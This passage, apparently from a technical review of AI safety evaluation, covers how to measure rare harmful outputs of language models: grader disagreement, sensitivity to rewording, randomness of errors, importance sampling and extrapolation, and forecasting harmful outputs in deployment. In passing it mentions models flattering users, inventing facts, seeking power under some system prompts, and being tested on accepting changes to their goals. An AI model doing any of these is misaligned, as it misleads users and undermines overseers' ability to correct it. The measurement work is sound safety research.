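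Switching to another grader makes a bigger difference. Larsen had both Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B label about 35,000 outputs from two of the models, and they gave the same label to 89.1% of them. Because most of the outputs were refusals, two graders who assigned labels at random, in the same proportions as these two, would agree about 71% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.62, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

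The graders agreed much less about which outputs were full compliance, the category that matters most. Llama gave 1,955 outputs that label and Claude gave it to 2,915, but they agreed on only 1,417, or 41% of the outputs that at least one of them labeled full compliance. The rate of full compliance was 5.6% by Llama's labels and 8.3% by Claude's.

When Larsen kept only the outputs on which both graders agreed, the flip rate fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. Larsen points out that this drop isn't a clean estimate of grader noise. Graders tend to disagree about borderline outputs, and a model that sometimes refuses and sometimes complies may well produce more of those, so removing them can also remove real variation in the model's behavior.

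Messing found a similar pattern with newer models. Graders rated about 94% of the responses from four models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, as safe. They disagreed mostly about the remaining 6%, often over whether a refusal was adequate. Differences between graders, in overall strictness and in how they treated particular responses and instructions, accounted for 73% of the variance in the average score. No single grader was responsible, since the figure stayed between 68% and 83% whichever grader Messing left out.

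A single grader's random inconsistency has little effect on the average score, because it cancels out over many responses and repeated judgments. Messing notes that the same inconsistency was large for individual responses. It matters more for deciding whether one output was harmful than for estimating an overall rate.

Even a fairly accurate grader can greatly overestimate a very low rate of harmful outputs. Suppose one output in 10,000 is harmful, and the grader catches 90% of harmful outputs and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones. In 100,000 runs, the model produces about ten harmful outputs. The grader catches about nine of them but also flags about 500 harmless outputs. The measured rate is 0.51%, about fifty times the true rate, and fewer than 2% of the flagged outputs are harmful.

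The tester could subtract the false alarms, but this would require a very precise estimate of the false-alarm rate. A tester who thought it was 0.49% instead of 0.5% would get a corrected rate of about two in 10,000, twice the true figure. Measuring the false-alarm rate to within 0.01 percentage points would take about 500,000 outputs already known to be harmless. Asking people to check the 509 flagged outputs is much less work.

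Running the same grader again on those 509 outputs helps only if its mistakes are random. If they are, the second pass will flag about 11 outputs, eight of them harmful. If the grader makes the same mistakes every time, it will flag all 509 again.

### Different wordings of the same request

Angell and colleagues tested what happens when a query's wording changes but its meaning doesn't. They took 309 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, another public benchmark, and had Grok-3, a model from xAI, rewrite each one 25 times. The rewrites were ordinary paraphrases, with no attempt to get past safeguards. They then estimated the per-query risk of each version with a method that can measure very small probabilities.

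Rewording a request often changed its risk by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Llama 3.1 8B, the risk was about one in eight million in the original wording and 28% in the riskiest rewrite. For another request, to Microsoft's Phi-4, it rose from about five in a trillion to 0.15%. These comparisons use the worst of 25 rewrites, and estimates as low as five in a trillion are necessarily rough. But the high estimates were supported when the researchers ran the riskiest rewrites repeatedly. It took fewer runs to get a harmful output, as the estimates predicted.

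Sending the original request to Llama 1,000 times would give about a 0.013% chance of getting a harmful output, while sending each of the 25 rewrites once would give at least a 28% chance. A tester who knew only the risk of the original wording would badly underestimate how easily an ordinary user could get a harmful output.

Angell and colleagues reworded the requests, which changed what the models produced. Messing reworded the instructions to the graders, leaving the models' responses unchanged, and found that differences in wording accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance in the average score. This difference in method is the main reason the two results seem to conflict. Messing's result has no bearing on how sensitive a model is to the wording of a request.

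Even for graders, the 0.5% covers only the effect that the instructions had on all of them alike. Another 12.4% of the variance came from instructions that made some graders stricter relative to others. A tester who uses one grader and one set of instructions can't detect this effect or average it out.

Messing also measured the effect of the wording given to the tested models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Average accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four versions of the prompt, and wording accounted for 2.7% of the variance in the average. Messing excluded a fifth version, which left out the instruction to answer with a letter and led to many cut-off responses. Including it and counting those responses as wrong would have raised wording's share of the variance to 70%. A finding that wording has a small effect therefore applies only to the kinds of wording tested.

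A huge difference in risk can also account for only a small share of variance. Suppose half the wordings of a request have a risk of one in ten million and the other half have a risk of one in a thousand. The risks differ by a factor of 10,000, but nearly all runs are harmless either way. The average risk is about 0.0005, so the total variance of a single run's score is also about 0.0005. The variance between wordings is about 0.0005², or 0.00000025, which is only 0.05% of the total. This share is small because it depends on absolute differences in risk, which are tiny here. The ratio still matters a great deal to a company with millions of users, because the riskier wordings produce 10,000 times as many harmful outputs over the same number of runs.

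Per-query risk is therefore stable only for an exact text and context, with the model, its settings, the way it runs on the server and the grader all held fixed. For many purposes a broader quantity is more useful, the risk of a request in any wording. If π(w) is the share of users making the request who would word it as w, and p(w) is the per-query risk of that wording, then

request-level risk = Σ π(w) p(w)

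where the sum runs over all the wordings. For the Llama request above, giving the 25 rewrites equal weight puts the request-level risk at 1.1% or more, since 28% divided by 25 is 1.1%. That is at least 80,000 times the risk of the original wording. The figure depends on how people really phrase the request, and Grok-3's paraphrases are only a stand-in for that.

The between-query variance can be split in the same way:

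between-query variance = variance between requests + average variance between wordings of the same request

A tester who wants to measure the request-level risk should normally use a different wording for each run. Suppose, for simplicity, that only one of the 25 rewrites in the Llama example has any risk. A tester who picks one rewrite at random and runs it 25 times has a 96% chance of picking a harmless one and seeing no failures. Running each of the 25 rewrites once takes the same number of runs and gives a 28% chance of seeing a failure. Repeating a single wording is still the right way to test whether that particular text fails reliably.

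### Longer reasoning and stronger models

Larsen's models are small and answer directly, whereas newer models often reason at length before they answer or carry out a task in many steps. Hägele and colleagues studied whether failures become more random or more systematic as models get stronger and reason for longer. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 models, some of which were among the best available in summer 2025.

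Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance between runs. The rest comes from bias, the difference between the model's average answer over at least 30 runs and the correct answer.

The measure needs a correct answer to compare with, so the researchers used multiple-choice questions, programming tasks with automatic tests, and multiple-choice safety questions about, for example, whether the model would accept changes to its goals.

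In all of these settings, errors were more random on the questions where the model reasoned for longer or took more actions. Such questions also tend to be harder, so the researchers compared runs of the same question. On a set of graduate-level science questions, runs with longer-than-usual reasoning were about as accurate as shorter ones, but their errors were more random. The researchers found much the same on the programming tasks when they compared runs with more and fewer actions.

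The effect of model size was less clear. The researchers compared Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters on MMLU. The larger models' errors were more systematic on easy questions and somewhat more random on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a procedure for finding the minimum of a mathematical function. Making these models larger reduced their systematic error faster than their random error.

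Results on model size should be interpreted carefully because error-incoherence can change when only the failure rate does. If a model has the same chance of failing every question on a right-or-wrong test, the squared-error version of error-incoherence is one minus that chance. A model that improves from failing half the time to failing a tenth of the time therefore goes from 50% to 90% error-incoherence, even though it makes fewer random errors. The result on reasoning length is more convincing in this respect. Models fail more often on questions that take longer reasoning, which would lower error-incoherence in this simple case, but it rose.

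Part of the measured randomness on the general knowledge and science questions also came from changes in the text. For each question, the researchers used ten different sets of worked examples and ran each set three times. The examples are part of the model's input, so these are ten different queries with three runs each. On the safety questions, they repeated the same text 30 times, so the wording can't explain the variation there.

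How a developer can reduce errors depends on whether they are random or systematic. Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers from o4-mini to the same question and found that the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, while the bias stayed the same. Taking the majority result, which is misleading in a test, can therefore be a useful safeguard. If each run has an independent 10% chance of a harmful decision, taking the majority of five reduces the chance to 0.9%. This works for model A but not for model B, whose failing queries always fail. It is also hard to apply to a model that takes actions, because some, such as deleting a file, may be impossible to undo.

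Hägele and colleagues take their results as evidence that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. RobertM disputes this in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026), arguing that in most of the experiments, larger models' errors were as random as smaller models' or less so. RobertM also objects that the ratio is a poor measure of danger, since a model can have a high error-incoherence while making hardly any errors and being extremely capable. Calling such a model "incoherent" wrongly suggests that it couldn't pursue a goal effectively.

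Hägele and colleagues accepted part of this criticism. In replies under RobertM's post, they agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion, and one of them suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. They also revised their own blog post to describe the relationship with model intelligence as inconsistent and to call the effect of longer tasks "our most robust finding". They still defend the broader conclusion, arguing that measured trends are a better guide to future systems than thought experiments.

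Even the finding about length has more than one possible explanation. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long argument can make more of the answer options look plausible than a short one can. The greater randomness would then come from the questions and have little to do with the models. Comparing runs of the same question doesn't rule this out. The cause matters less for planning a test, because if failures on long tasks are more random for any reason, a single run of each task will be a less reliable guide to which tasks are risky.

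The cause of a failure matters for fixing it, and failures that look random may have several causes. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* distinguishes a model that loses track of safety information from earlier in a long task, one that never looks for information it needs, and one that has the information but weighs it badly. The post proposes repeating the safety information just before the decision and, separately, giving the model an explicit chance to ask for more. If either change prevents the failure, that suggests its cause. The author expects lost information to explain most of the randomness on long tasks but reports no experiment testing this.

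## Estimating very small failure probabilities

A tester can measure a per-query risk by repeating the query, as long as failures are fairly common. If the risk is one in a million, 10,000 runs have a 99% chance of producing no failures. For risks this small, a tester can settle for an upper bound or use extra information, such as information from a less safe version of the model, to reduce the number of runs needed.

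### What zero failures shows

If a query's risk is p, the chance that k independent runs are all harmless is (1−p)ᵏ. After k harmless runs, a tester can rule out any risk that would have made this result less than 5% likely. Setting (1−p)ᵏ equal to 0.05 gives the 95% upper bound:

1 − 0.05^(1/k) ≈ 3/k

A hundred harmless runs therefore show only that the risk is below about 3%, and 10,000 show that it is below about 0.03%. Establishing "five-nines" reliability, meaning at most one failure in 100,000, takes 300,000 harmless runs. Kim, Gu and colleagues argue in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that near-perfect benchmark scores often hide the need to measure reliability at this level, and that tight bounds take too many runs to be practical.

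The bound applies to the risk of a single query if all k runs used that query. If the tester instead ran k randomly chosen queries once each, it applies to the average risk over the query distribution, and any one of those queries could still be very risky. A tester who runs 100 random queries 100 times each can't claim an average below 0.03%, because model B, with an average of 1%, would pass that test 37% of the time. The safe bound on the average is 3%, calculated from the 100 queries rather than the 10,000 runs.

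When some runs fail, the exact binomial interval applies the same reasoning to both a lower and an upper bound. The lower bound is the risk that would give a 2.5% chance of at least as many failures as the tester saw, and the upper bound is the risk that would give a 2.5% chance of at most that many. Ten failures in 10,000 runs give an interval from about 0.00048 to 0.0018. (A footnote by Angell and colleagues misprints the upper bound as 0.00018.) A single failure in 10,000 runs gives an interval from 0.0000025 to 0.00056, so the upper bound is more than 200 times the lower.

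For rare failures, the relative standard error is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of failures, so a relative standard error of 10% requires about 100 failures. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that this means about 100 billion runs for a risk of one in a billion.

### Ten thousand runs of each query

Angell and colleagues showed how much a single run can miss. They ran 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, with no added text to get past safeguards, 10,000 times each at temperature 1 on five open models. They also ran each request once with greedy decoding. The grader scored outputs from 0 to 1, and they counted scores of 0.75 or more as harmful.

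| Model | Queries that failed in one greedy run | Queries that failed at least once in 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The two columns differ in temperature as well as in the number of runs, so repetition may not explain the whole increase. A single run at temperature 1 would be a better baseline.

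The right-hand column gives the share of queries that fail at least once in 10,000 runs, which doesn't measure their typical risk. If every query had a one in 7,400 chance of failing on each run, the column would show about 74%, the same as for Llama 3.1 8B, but the harmful output rate would be only 0.0135%. A model that always fails on 1% of queries and never on the rest would have 1% in that column, although its harmful output rate would be more than 70 times as high. A failure in 10,000 runs shows that a query's risk isn't zero, but a tester needs the number of failures for each query to estimate how large the risk is.

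Grader errors also have a large effect on this measure. If the grader wrongly flagged one harmless output in 10,000, about 63% of perfectly safe queries would appear to fail at least once. Olmo's result of 17.9% is somewhat reassuring, because it means the grader's false-alarm rate on Olmo's outputs averages below about two in 100,000, assuming the rate is similar for every query. The grader could still make more mistakes on the other models' outputs.

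Llama 3.1 8B at first failed on fewer queries than Qwen 2.5 7B, but after about 1,000 runs per query it had failed on more. This would be expected if Qwen had more queries with a sizable risk and Llama had more with a small one. Both rankings are valid, but the average per-query risk matters more for users who send each request once, and the chance of at least one failure in many runs matters more for an attacker who can keep trying.

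### Importance sampling

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by drawing them from a different model in which failures are common. For harmful outputs, this stand-in is a less safe variant of the tested model. The variant's own failure rate would greatly overstate the risk, so the tester corrects for the difference as follows:

1. Draw an output from the stand-in and have the grader label it.
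2. If it is harmless, count it as zero.
3. If it is harmful, compute the probability that each model would produce exactly that output, and divide the tested model's probability by the stand-in's. The result is the output's weight.
4. Repeat k times, add up the weights and divide by k.

Write P(x) for the tested model's probability of output x, Q(x) for the stand-in's, and h(x) for the label, 1 if harmful and 0 if not. The estimate of the per-query risk is then

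p̂ = (1/k) Σ [P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ)] × h(xᵢ)

where the outputs x₁ to xₖ come from the stand-in. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average, because the stand-in produces a harmful output x with probability Q(x) and the output then counts for P(x)/Q(x). Multiplying the two gives P(x), and adding this up over all harmful outputs gives p. The argument requires that the stand-in can produce every harmful output that the tested model can.

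Suppose a query has only two possible harmful outputs, with a combined probability of one in a thousand. The table compares two stand-ins that each fail about half the time.

| Output | Tested model | Stand-in 1 | Weight | Stand-in 2 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First harmful output | 0.0002 | 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.5 | 0.0004 |
| Second harmful output | 0.0008 | 0.4 | 0.002 | 0.0001 | 8 |
| All harmless outputs | 0.999 | 0.5 | – | 0.4999 | – |

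A hundred runs of stand-in 1 will include about 50 failures, each with a weight of 0.002. The estimate is 50 × 0.002 / 100 = 0.001, the correct value, with a relative standard error of 10%. Plain sampling would need about 100,000 runs for the same precision.

Stand-in 2 almost never produces the second output, which accounts for four fifths of the true risk. In 99 tests out of 100, the tester sees only the first output and gets an estimate near 0.0002, a fifth of the true value. In the remaining test, the second output appears once, with a weight of 8, and the estimate rises to about 0.08, 80 times the true value. The estimates average 0.001, so the method is still unbiased, but hardly any single test gives a useful estimate. Reaching a standard error of 10% with stand-in 2 would take about 640,000 runs, over six times as many as plain sampling.

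Yang and colleagues split the error into two parts that explain this difference. If r is the share of the stand-in's runs that fail, the squared relative error is

(1/k) × [(1−r)/r + D/r]

where D measures how unevenly the stand-in increases the probabilities of different failures. Both stand-ins have r of about 0.5, but D is zero for the first and about 3,200 for the second. Making the variant more harmful increases r but can also increase D, so the most harmful variant isn't necessarily the best one to use.

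A tester usually can't see this problem in the data. One common diagnostic, the effective sample size, falls when the weights are unequal. In most tests with stand-in 2, all observed failures have the same weight, so the diagnostic looks perfect. Yang and colleagues warn that it can't be used to certify anything about failures missing from the sample.

Long outputs are more likely to have large weights because an output's weight is the product of one ratio per token. If the stand-in's probability is 5% lower than the tested model's at each of 100 tokens, the output's weight is about 170.

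### How well importance sampling works

Angell and colleagues tested this method on the same 313 requests. For each tested model, they used a tenth of the requests to choose the less safe variant likely to give the smallest error. Most estimates from 1,000 runs of that variant agreed closely with estimates from 10,000 plain runs. Overall, importance sampling matched plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer runs. It could estimate risks of around one in 10,000 from 500 runs, which also revealed more queries with some risk than 1,000 plain runs did.

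The researchers also estimated how often two models flattered users or made up facts in reply to ordinary but leading questions. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every number of runs tested, and it helped most with flattery, the rarer behavior.

The researchers left out queries with no failures in 10,000 plain runs, so these comparisons cover only risks large enough for that many runs to detect. In their rewording experiment, they also reported much smaller risks for some requests in the original wording, including several below one in a million. Those figures are reliable only if the method works equally well at risks too small for 10,000 plain runs to check.

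A grader's false alarms can also distort the estimate more here than in plain sampling. The tested model refuses more often than the variant does, so a refusal typically has a weight above 1. If the grader mistakes one refusal with a weight of 2 for a harmful output, the error adds 0.002 to an estimate from 1,000 runs, which is 20 times a true risk of one in 10,000. A tester should read the flagged outputs with the largest weights before trusting the result.

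Angell and colleagues' method requires access to the model's weights (the learned numbers inside the model), so an outside tester can't apply it to a model available only as an online service.

Yang and colleagues extended importance sampling to far rarer events, though the events were harmless and the models small. They tested GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 on outputs of 10 to 50 tokens. Most of the 319 events were the appearance of a particular token, because the researchers could calculate these probabilities accurately even when the token never appeared. For each run, they could add up the probabilities the model gave the token at each step until the token first appeared or the output ended. This sum is an unbiased estimate of the chance that the token appears at all, so even runs without the token contribute some information.

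Yang and colleagues trained a separate stand-in for each event. For GPT-2 events with probabilities between one in a billion and one in ten million, 95% of estimates from 128 runs were within a factor of about 15 of the true value. For events between one in 100 million and one in ten million, the method used less than 1/800 as much computation as plain sampling, including the training.

The savings in computation were much smaller for more complicated events. When the event was three particular tokens appearing in any order, the largest saving was about 11-fold, for an event with a probability of about four in a million. For a similar event with a probability of about two in 10,000, plain sampling needed less than a quarter of the computation, because training the stand-in took more computation than it saved. Harmful outputs can take many more forms than three tokens in any order, so the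 800-fold figure is weak evidence of how much computation a safety test would save.

### Extrapolating from a less safe model

Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, also use a less safe variant but replace the weights with a trend line. Before each token, both models compute their scores for every possible next token, and the method blends the two sets:

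blended score = α × (tested model's score) + (1−α) × (variant's score)

This is the variant at α = 0 and the tested model at α = 1. The tester measures the failure rate at several values of α where failures are common enough to count. Pernice and Aranguri found that below a failure rate of about 50%, the logarithm of the rate falls roughly linearly as α increases. They fit a line to those points and extend it to α = 1.

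For example, if the failure rate is 10% at α = 0.6 and 1% at α = 0.7, it falls tenfold with each step of 0.1, and extending the line to α = 1 gives a rate of one in 100,000. Extending a line this far magnifies small errors. If the tester used 100 runs per point and saw two failures instead of one at α = 0.7, the predicted rate would be 16 times higher. The real procedure takes measurements at steps of 0.05, so it usually fits the line to more than two points, but random variation in the measured rates still affects the slope.

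Pernice and Aranguri tested the method on Qwen 3 4B with requests from HarmBench. They kept the requests that produced no harmful output in 100 runs, then split these by whether they produced any in 100,000 runs. They measured how well each method's estimates separated the two groups using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen request from the riskier group gets a higher estimate than one from the safer group. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The new method matched plain sampling's AUROC with up to 30 times fewer runs.

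AUROC depends only on the order of the estimates, so it would be the same if every estimate were 1,000 times too high. The 30-fold saving therefore applies to finding the riskier requests. It doesn't show that the estimated probabilities are accurate enough to predict how many harmful outputs a deployed model will produce.

The new method also beat importance sampling in this test, but the comparison used the less safe variant as the stand-in without adjusting it. Angell and colleagues chose their stand-ins to reduce error, so the test doesn't show which method is better when both are well tuned.

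A commenter on Pernice and Aranguri's post describes a case in which extrapolation would fail. Suppose the tested model calls users "buffoon" once in 100,000 runs and "numbskull" once in a million, while the variant often says "numbskull" and almost never "buffoon". Blending in the variant makes "numbskull" more common but not "buffoon", so extrapolation gives an estimate of about one in a million, when the true rate of insults is 11 in a million. Importance sampling has the same difficulty with stand-in 2, but enough runs would eventually correct its estimate, whereas more runs at the same values of α would not correct the extrapolation.

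Extrapolation works with any test that has a pass-or-fail result. Pernice and Aranguri suggest applying it to a whole series of automated attacks on a model, including multi-turn conversations, but they tested it only on single requests.

### Searching with a score

Some methods do not need a less safe variant of the model if the tester can measure how close an output is to failing. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, adapted one such method from physics. They used it to estimate how often a model with 8 million parameters that writes children's stories would continue a fixed opening with text that was very hard to read. They scored the outputs with a standard readability formula based on word and sentence length.

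The method starts with one story, cuts it at some point and has the model rewrite everything after the cut. It then accepts or rejects the new version by a rule that favors less readable text. Repeating this thousands of times produces stories that the model would almost never write by chance. The researchers ran the method with several strengths of this preference and combined the results, correcting for the preference, to recover the model's original probabilities. They could estimate probabilities orders of magnitude smaller than plain sampling could with about the same number of tokens. When they doubled the length of the search, some of the smallest estimates changed by nearly 100%, so they regard these as correct only to the order of magnitude.

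Many of the rare outputs that the search found were long repetitions of one syllable, such as the character name "Trurururu". The model assigned these texts a surprisingly high probability. A tester who looked only for long words and complicated sentences might have missed them.

The basic version of this method needs only the model's outputs, so it could work on an online service that lets users resume a partly written output. But it needs a score that changes gradually as an output gets closer to a failure, and many harms don't have an obvious one. In Yang and colleagues' tests on their single-token events, the method was accurate for moderately rare events but never found any with a probability below about one in 100,000.

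### When the chance is in the input

All the methods so far estimate the risk of a fixed query whose output varies. In a 2024 paper for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Wu and Hilton studied the opposite case, where the input is random and determines the output. Their models always chose the top-scoring token, so each input either always produced a given token or never did, as in model B. They tried to estimate what share of inputs produced the token.

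Wu and Hilton used models with one, two or four layers and inputs made of tokens drawn at random from eight distributions. The target tokens had true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and each method could run the model only about 65,000 times. Importance sampling gave the best results. It drew inputs from an altered distribution that made the target token more likely, then weighted each input by its probability under the original distribution divided by its probability under the altered one.

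The calculation was possible because the researchers had defined the input distribution themselves. A model can compute the exact probability of any output it produces, but no formula gives the probability that a real user will send a particular query. This makes importance sampling much harder to apply to the choice of query than to the sampling of the model's output.

Wu and Hilton also tested methods that work without finding a failure, by fitting a distribution to numbers inside the model and extending it to values that would trigger the token. These methods did worse than importance sampling but better than plain sampling, and in some cases they may be the only option. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a function whose outputs look random. Importance sampling fails there because finding an input that gives a chosen output is practically impossible, but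 treating the output as random gives a good estimate immediately.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026), a follow-up on similar small models, found that the best method depends on which errors are worse. The paper's new method was generally more accurate when underestimates and overestimates counted about equally. One of Wu and Hilton's older methods could do better when underestimates counted much more, because it tended to overestimate. A developer deciding whether a model is safe to release may prefer overestimates, although too many false alarms could waste effort on harmless cases.

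In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues estimated the risk from rare inputs without access to a model's internals. They tested ten open models and two commercial ones, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, for wasteful behavior such as extremely long outputs. Their method breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. It runs a batch of random prompts, keeps those with the longest outputs, generates similar prompts whose outputs are at least as long, and repeats. If three rounds each keep the top tenth, and a fifth of the outputs in the final batch exceed the length limit, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or one in 5,000.

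The prompts were strings of tokens drawn from an artificial distribution, and the estimated probabilities varied substantially when the researchers changed that distribution. Eshra and colleagues say the results are useful for comparing models under the same conditions but don't estimate how often the behavior occurs in ordinary use.

### What each method assumes

Every method that saves runs relies on an assumption in their place.

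| Method | What the tester needs | Main assumption | Likely error if it is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | Outputs | None beyond independent runs | – |
| Importance sampling over outputs | A less safe variant, and output probabilities from both models | The variant fails in the same ways as the tested model | Usually too low, occasionally far too high |
| Extrapolation between models | A less safe variant, and token scores from both models | The trend stays straight all the way to the tested model | Too low or too high, even with more runs |
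| Searching with a score | Outputs and a gradual score | The score leads to all the main kinds of failure | Too low, or no failures found |
| Sampling over artificial inputs | A defined input distribution | Real queries resemble the artificial ones | A correct estimate for the wrong queries |

Plain runs can show that an estimate is much too high, but they are much less useful for detecting one that is too low. If a method gives a risk of one in 1,000 and 10,000 plain runs produce no failures, the estimate is almost certainly too high. If the method gives one in a million and the true risk is one in 50,000, there is an 82% chance that 10,000 plain runs will produce no failures. A second variant, made less safe in a different way, may help. If the two variants give very different estimates, at least one estimate is wrong, and the failures that only one variant produces are a good place to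 start looking for the reason.

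## From per-query risk to the number of harmful outputs in deployment

A developer who has estimated per-query risks usually wants to know how many harmful outputs the deployed model will produce, and whether it will produce any. The between-query share doesn't affect either answer if every query is new and run only once, but it makes a large difference when users retry a query or many of them send the same text.

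### Queries run once each

Suppose a developer has a list of n queries and knows the risk of each. Query i produces a harmless output with probability 1 − pᵢ. Because the runs are independent, the chance that all n outputs are harmless is the product of these terms. The aggregate risk, the probability of at least one harmful output, is therefore

1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ)

If 10,000 queries each have a one in 5,000 risk of producing a harmful output, the aggregate risk, meaning the chance of at least one harmful output, is 86%. Jones and colleagues also found in their experiments that the aggregate risk could be high even though no single query had a high risk. A developer who looked only for individually dangerous queries would miss the aggregate risk.

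The aggregate risk of a known list of queries depends on how the risk is spread across queries. In model A, every query has a risk of 1%, so any list of 100 queries has an aggregate risk of 63%. In model B, one query in a hundred always fails and the rest never do, so a list's aggregate risk is 100% if it contains a failing query and zero if it doesn't.

Before the queries arrive, though, the developer doesn't know which kind of list B will get. The chance that 100 random queries include at least one that always fails is 63%, the same as A's aggregate risk. This match is exact, and it holds for any distribution of p. If the n queries are independent draws from the query distribution, then

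P(no harmful output) = E[∏(1 − pᵢ)] = ∏ E[1 − pᵢ] = (1 − μ)ⁿ

Each output is harmful with probability E[p] = μ, independently of the others, so the number of harmful outputs follows a binomial distribution with n trials and probability μ.

For fresh queries, then, a tester can forecast the count from μ alone, without knowing the between-query share.

Learning the risk pᵢ of each query as it arrives would remove a fraction of the count's variance equal to the between-query share. The developer could then predict B's count exactly, but the prediction for A wouldn't improve.

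### One failure expected, none observed

The count is still random when the developer knows μ exactly. Suppose users send a million fresh queries with an average risk of one in a million. The expected number of harmful outputs is one, but the actual number varies:

| Harmful outputs | Probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 37% |
| 1 | 37% |
| 2 | 18% |
| 3 or more | 8% |

The chance of at least one harmful output in a million queries is 63%. Angell and colleagues use the same figures in a footnote but equate this probability with the expected count, giving 1 for both. The two are nearly equal only when the expected count is small. With 10,000 queries, for example, the expected count is 0.01 and the probability is 0.00995. It takes three million queries to make at least one harmful output 95% likely.

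Luck matters less at higher volumes. At 2.5 billion queries a day, the expected count of about 2,500 harmful outputs has a standard deviation of 50, or about 2%. Luck matters most for behaviors that a developer expects to see a few times or not at all, which may include the most serious ones.

Random variation makes it hard to score a forecast on a single deployment. Suppose one forecaster gives a 63% chance of at least one harmful output, another gives 10%, and the first is right. In 37% of deployments there are no harmful outputs, and the second forecaster gets the better score. Ten such deployments would usually show which forecaster is right, because the first forecast implies about ten harmful outputs in total and the second implies about one. Seeing exactly one harmful output in a million queries also leaves the per-query risk uncertain, with a 95% interval from about one in 40 million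 to one in 180,000.

Another way to reduce the noise is to compare the forecast with the risk instead of the outcome. Jones and colleagues did this by drawing simulated deployment queries and calculating the aggregate risk from their individual risks. This removes the random variation in how the model responds to each query, but not the variation in which queries are drawn, so they repeated each simulation with ten different draws. The method would not reduce the noise for a model like B, because every p is 0 or 1.

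In practice the forecaster doesn't know μ exactly. Suppose μ is equally likely to be zero or two in a million. The expected number of harmful outputs in a million queries is still one, but the chance of at least one is 43%, compared with 63% if μ were known to be one in a million. A larger deployment doesn't average this uncertainty away, because the same μ applies to every query. A forecast should therefore give a probability for each range of counts as well as the expected number.

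### Trying the same query again

If users run each query K times, the share of queries that fail at least once is, on average,

1 − E[(1−p)ᴷ]

This depends on the whole distribution of p. The table adds a model C, whose average risk is also 1% but whose between-query share is one half. Its risks follow a beta distribution, a standard way to describe how probabilities vary, with parameters 0.01 and 0.99. Most of C's queries have a tiny risk and a few have a large one.

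| Runs per query | Queries in A that have failed | Queries in C that have failed | Queries in B that have failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 2.9% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 5.1% | 1% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 7.2% | 1% |

For a given average risk μ, the share of queries that produce at least one harmful output in K attempts is highest when all queries are equally risky. This is because (1−p)ᴷ, the chance that a query with risk p produces no harmful output in K attempts, is convex in p, so its average across queries is at least (1−μ)ᴷ. A developer who treats retries as fresh queries would estimate the share as 1 − (1−μ)ᴷ, which is an upper limit and may be far too high.

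Average risk and the between-query share aren't enough to forecast how many queries will produce a harmful output over repeated runs. Suppose one model fails half the time on 2% of queries and never on the rest. After 100 runs of each query, it will have failed at least once on about 2% of them. A second model always fails on 0.5% of queries and fails 0.5% of the time on the others. Its average risk and between-query share are about the same as the first model's, but after 100 runs it will have failed at least once on about 40% of queries. To forecast the effect of retries, a tester also has to know how many queries have small risks and how small those risks are.

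A and B can produce the same number of harmful outputs even when different numbers of queries fail. If 1,000 users each run their own query exactly 100 times, both produce about 1,000 harmful outputs, which come from about 634 queries in A and from ten queries that fail every time in B. If users instead stop at the first harmful output, A produces about 634 harmful outputs and B about ten.

Stopping also lowers B's rate in the developer's logs to about 0.01% of runs, because the users who keep trying are the ones whose queries never fail. A's rate stays at 1%. To compare the logs with a test that ran each query once, the developer should therefore count only first attempts.

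A harmless run is evidence that a query has low risk, unless all queries are equally risky. In model C, the expected risk of a query is 1% before any runs, 0.5% after one harmless run and 0.01% after 99. Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026), in *More Bang for the Buck*, use this reasoning to decide how to divide a fixed number of attempts among many problems. They prove that the best way to solve as many as possible is to try each problem once before returning to any, and to drop each one once it is solved. This holds for any spread of difficulty, and also when the grader makes mistakes, as long as its miss rate and false-alarm rate add up to less than one.

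Meir and colleagues tested the method on programming, mathematics and reasoning problems, but a tester looking for many different harmful outputs can follow the same rule. Running 10,000 fresh queries once each finds about 100 failing queries in each of the three models. Using the same 10,000 runs to try 100 queries 100 times each finds about 63 in model A, five in C and one in B.

### Many users sending the same text

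Companies that build products on a language model often put the same instructions, called a system prompt, before every user's message. Jones and colleagues point out that each system prompt brings its own risk. For example, telling a model to act as a health assistant might make it more likely to choose options that increase its power. Queries that share a system prompt tend to produce harmful outputs together, so the number of harmful outputs varies more than the binomial distribution predicts.

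Suppose N runs come from templates that users send m times each. Two runs of the same template have a correlation equal to the share of the variance that lies between templates. The variance of the count is then

Nμ(1−μ) × [1 + (m−1) × share]

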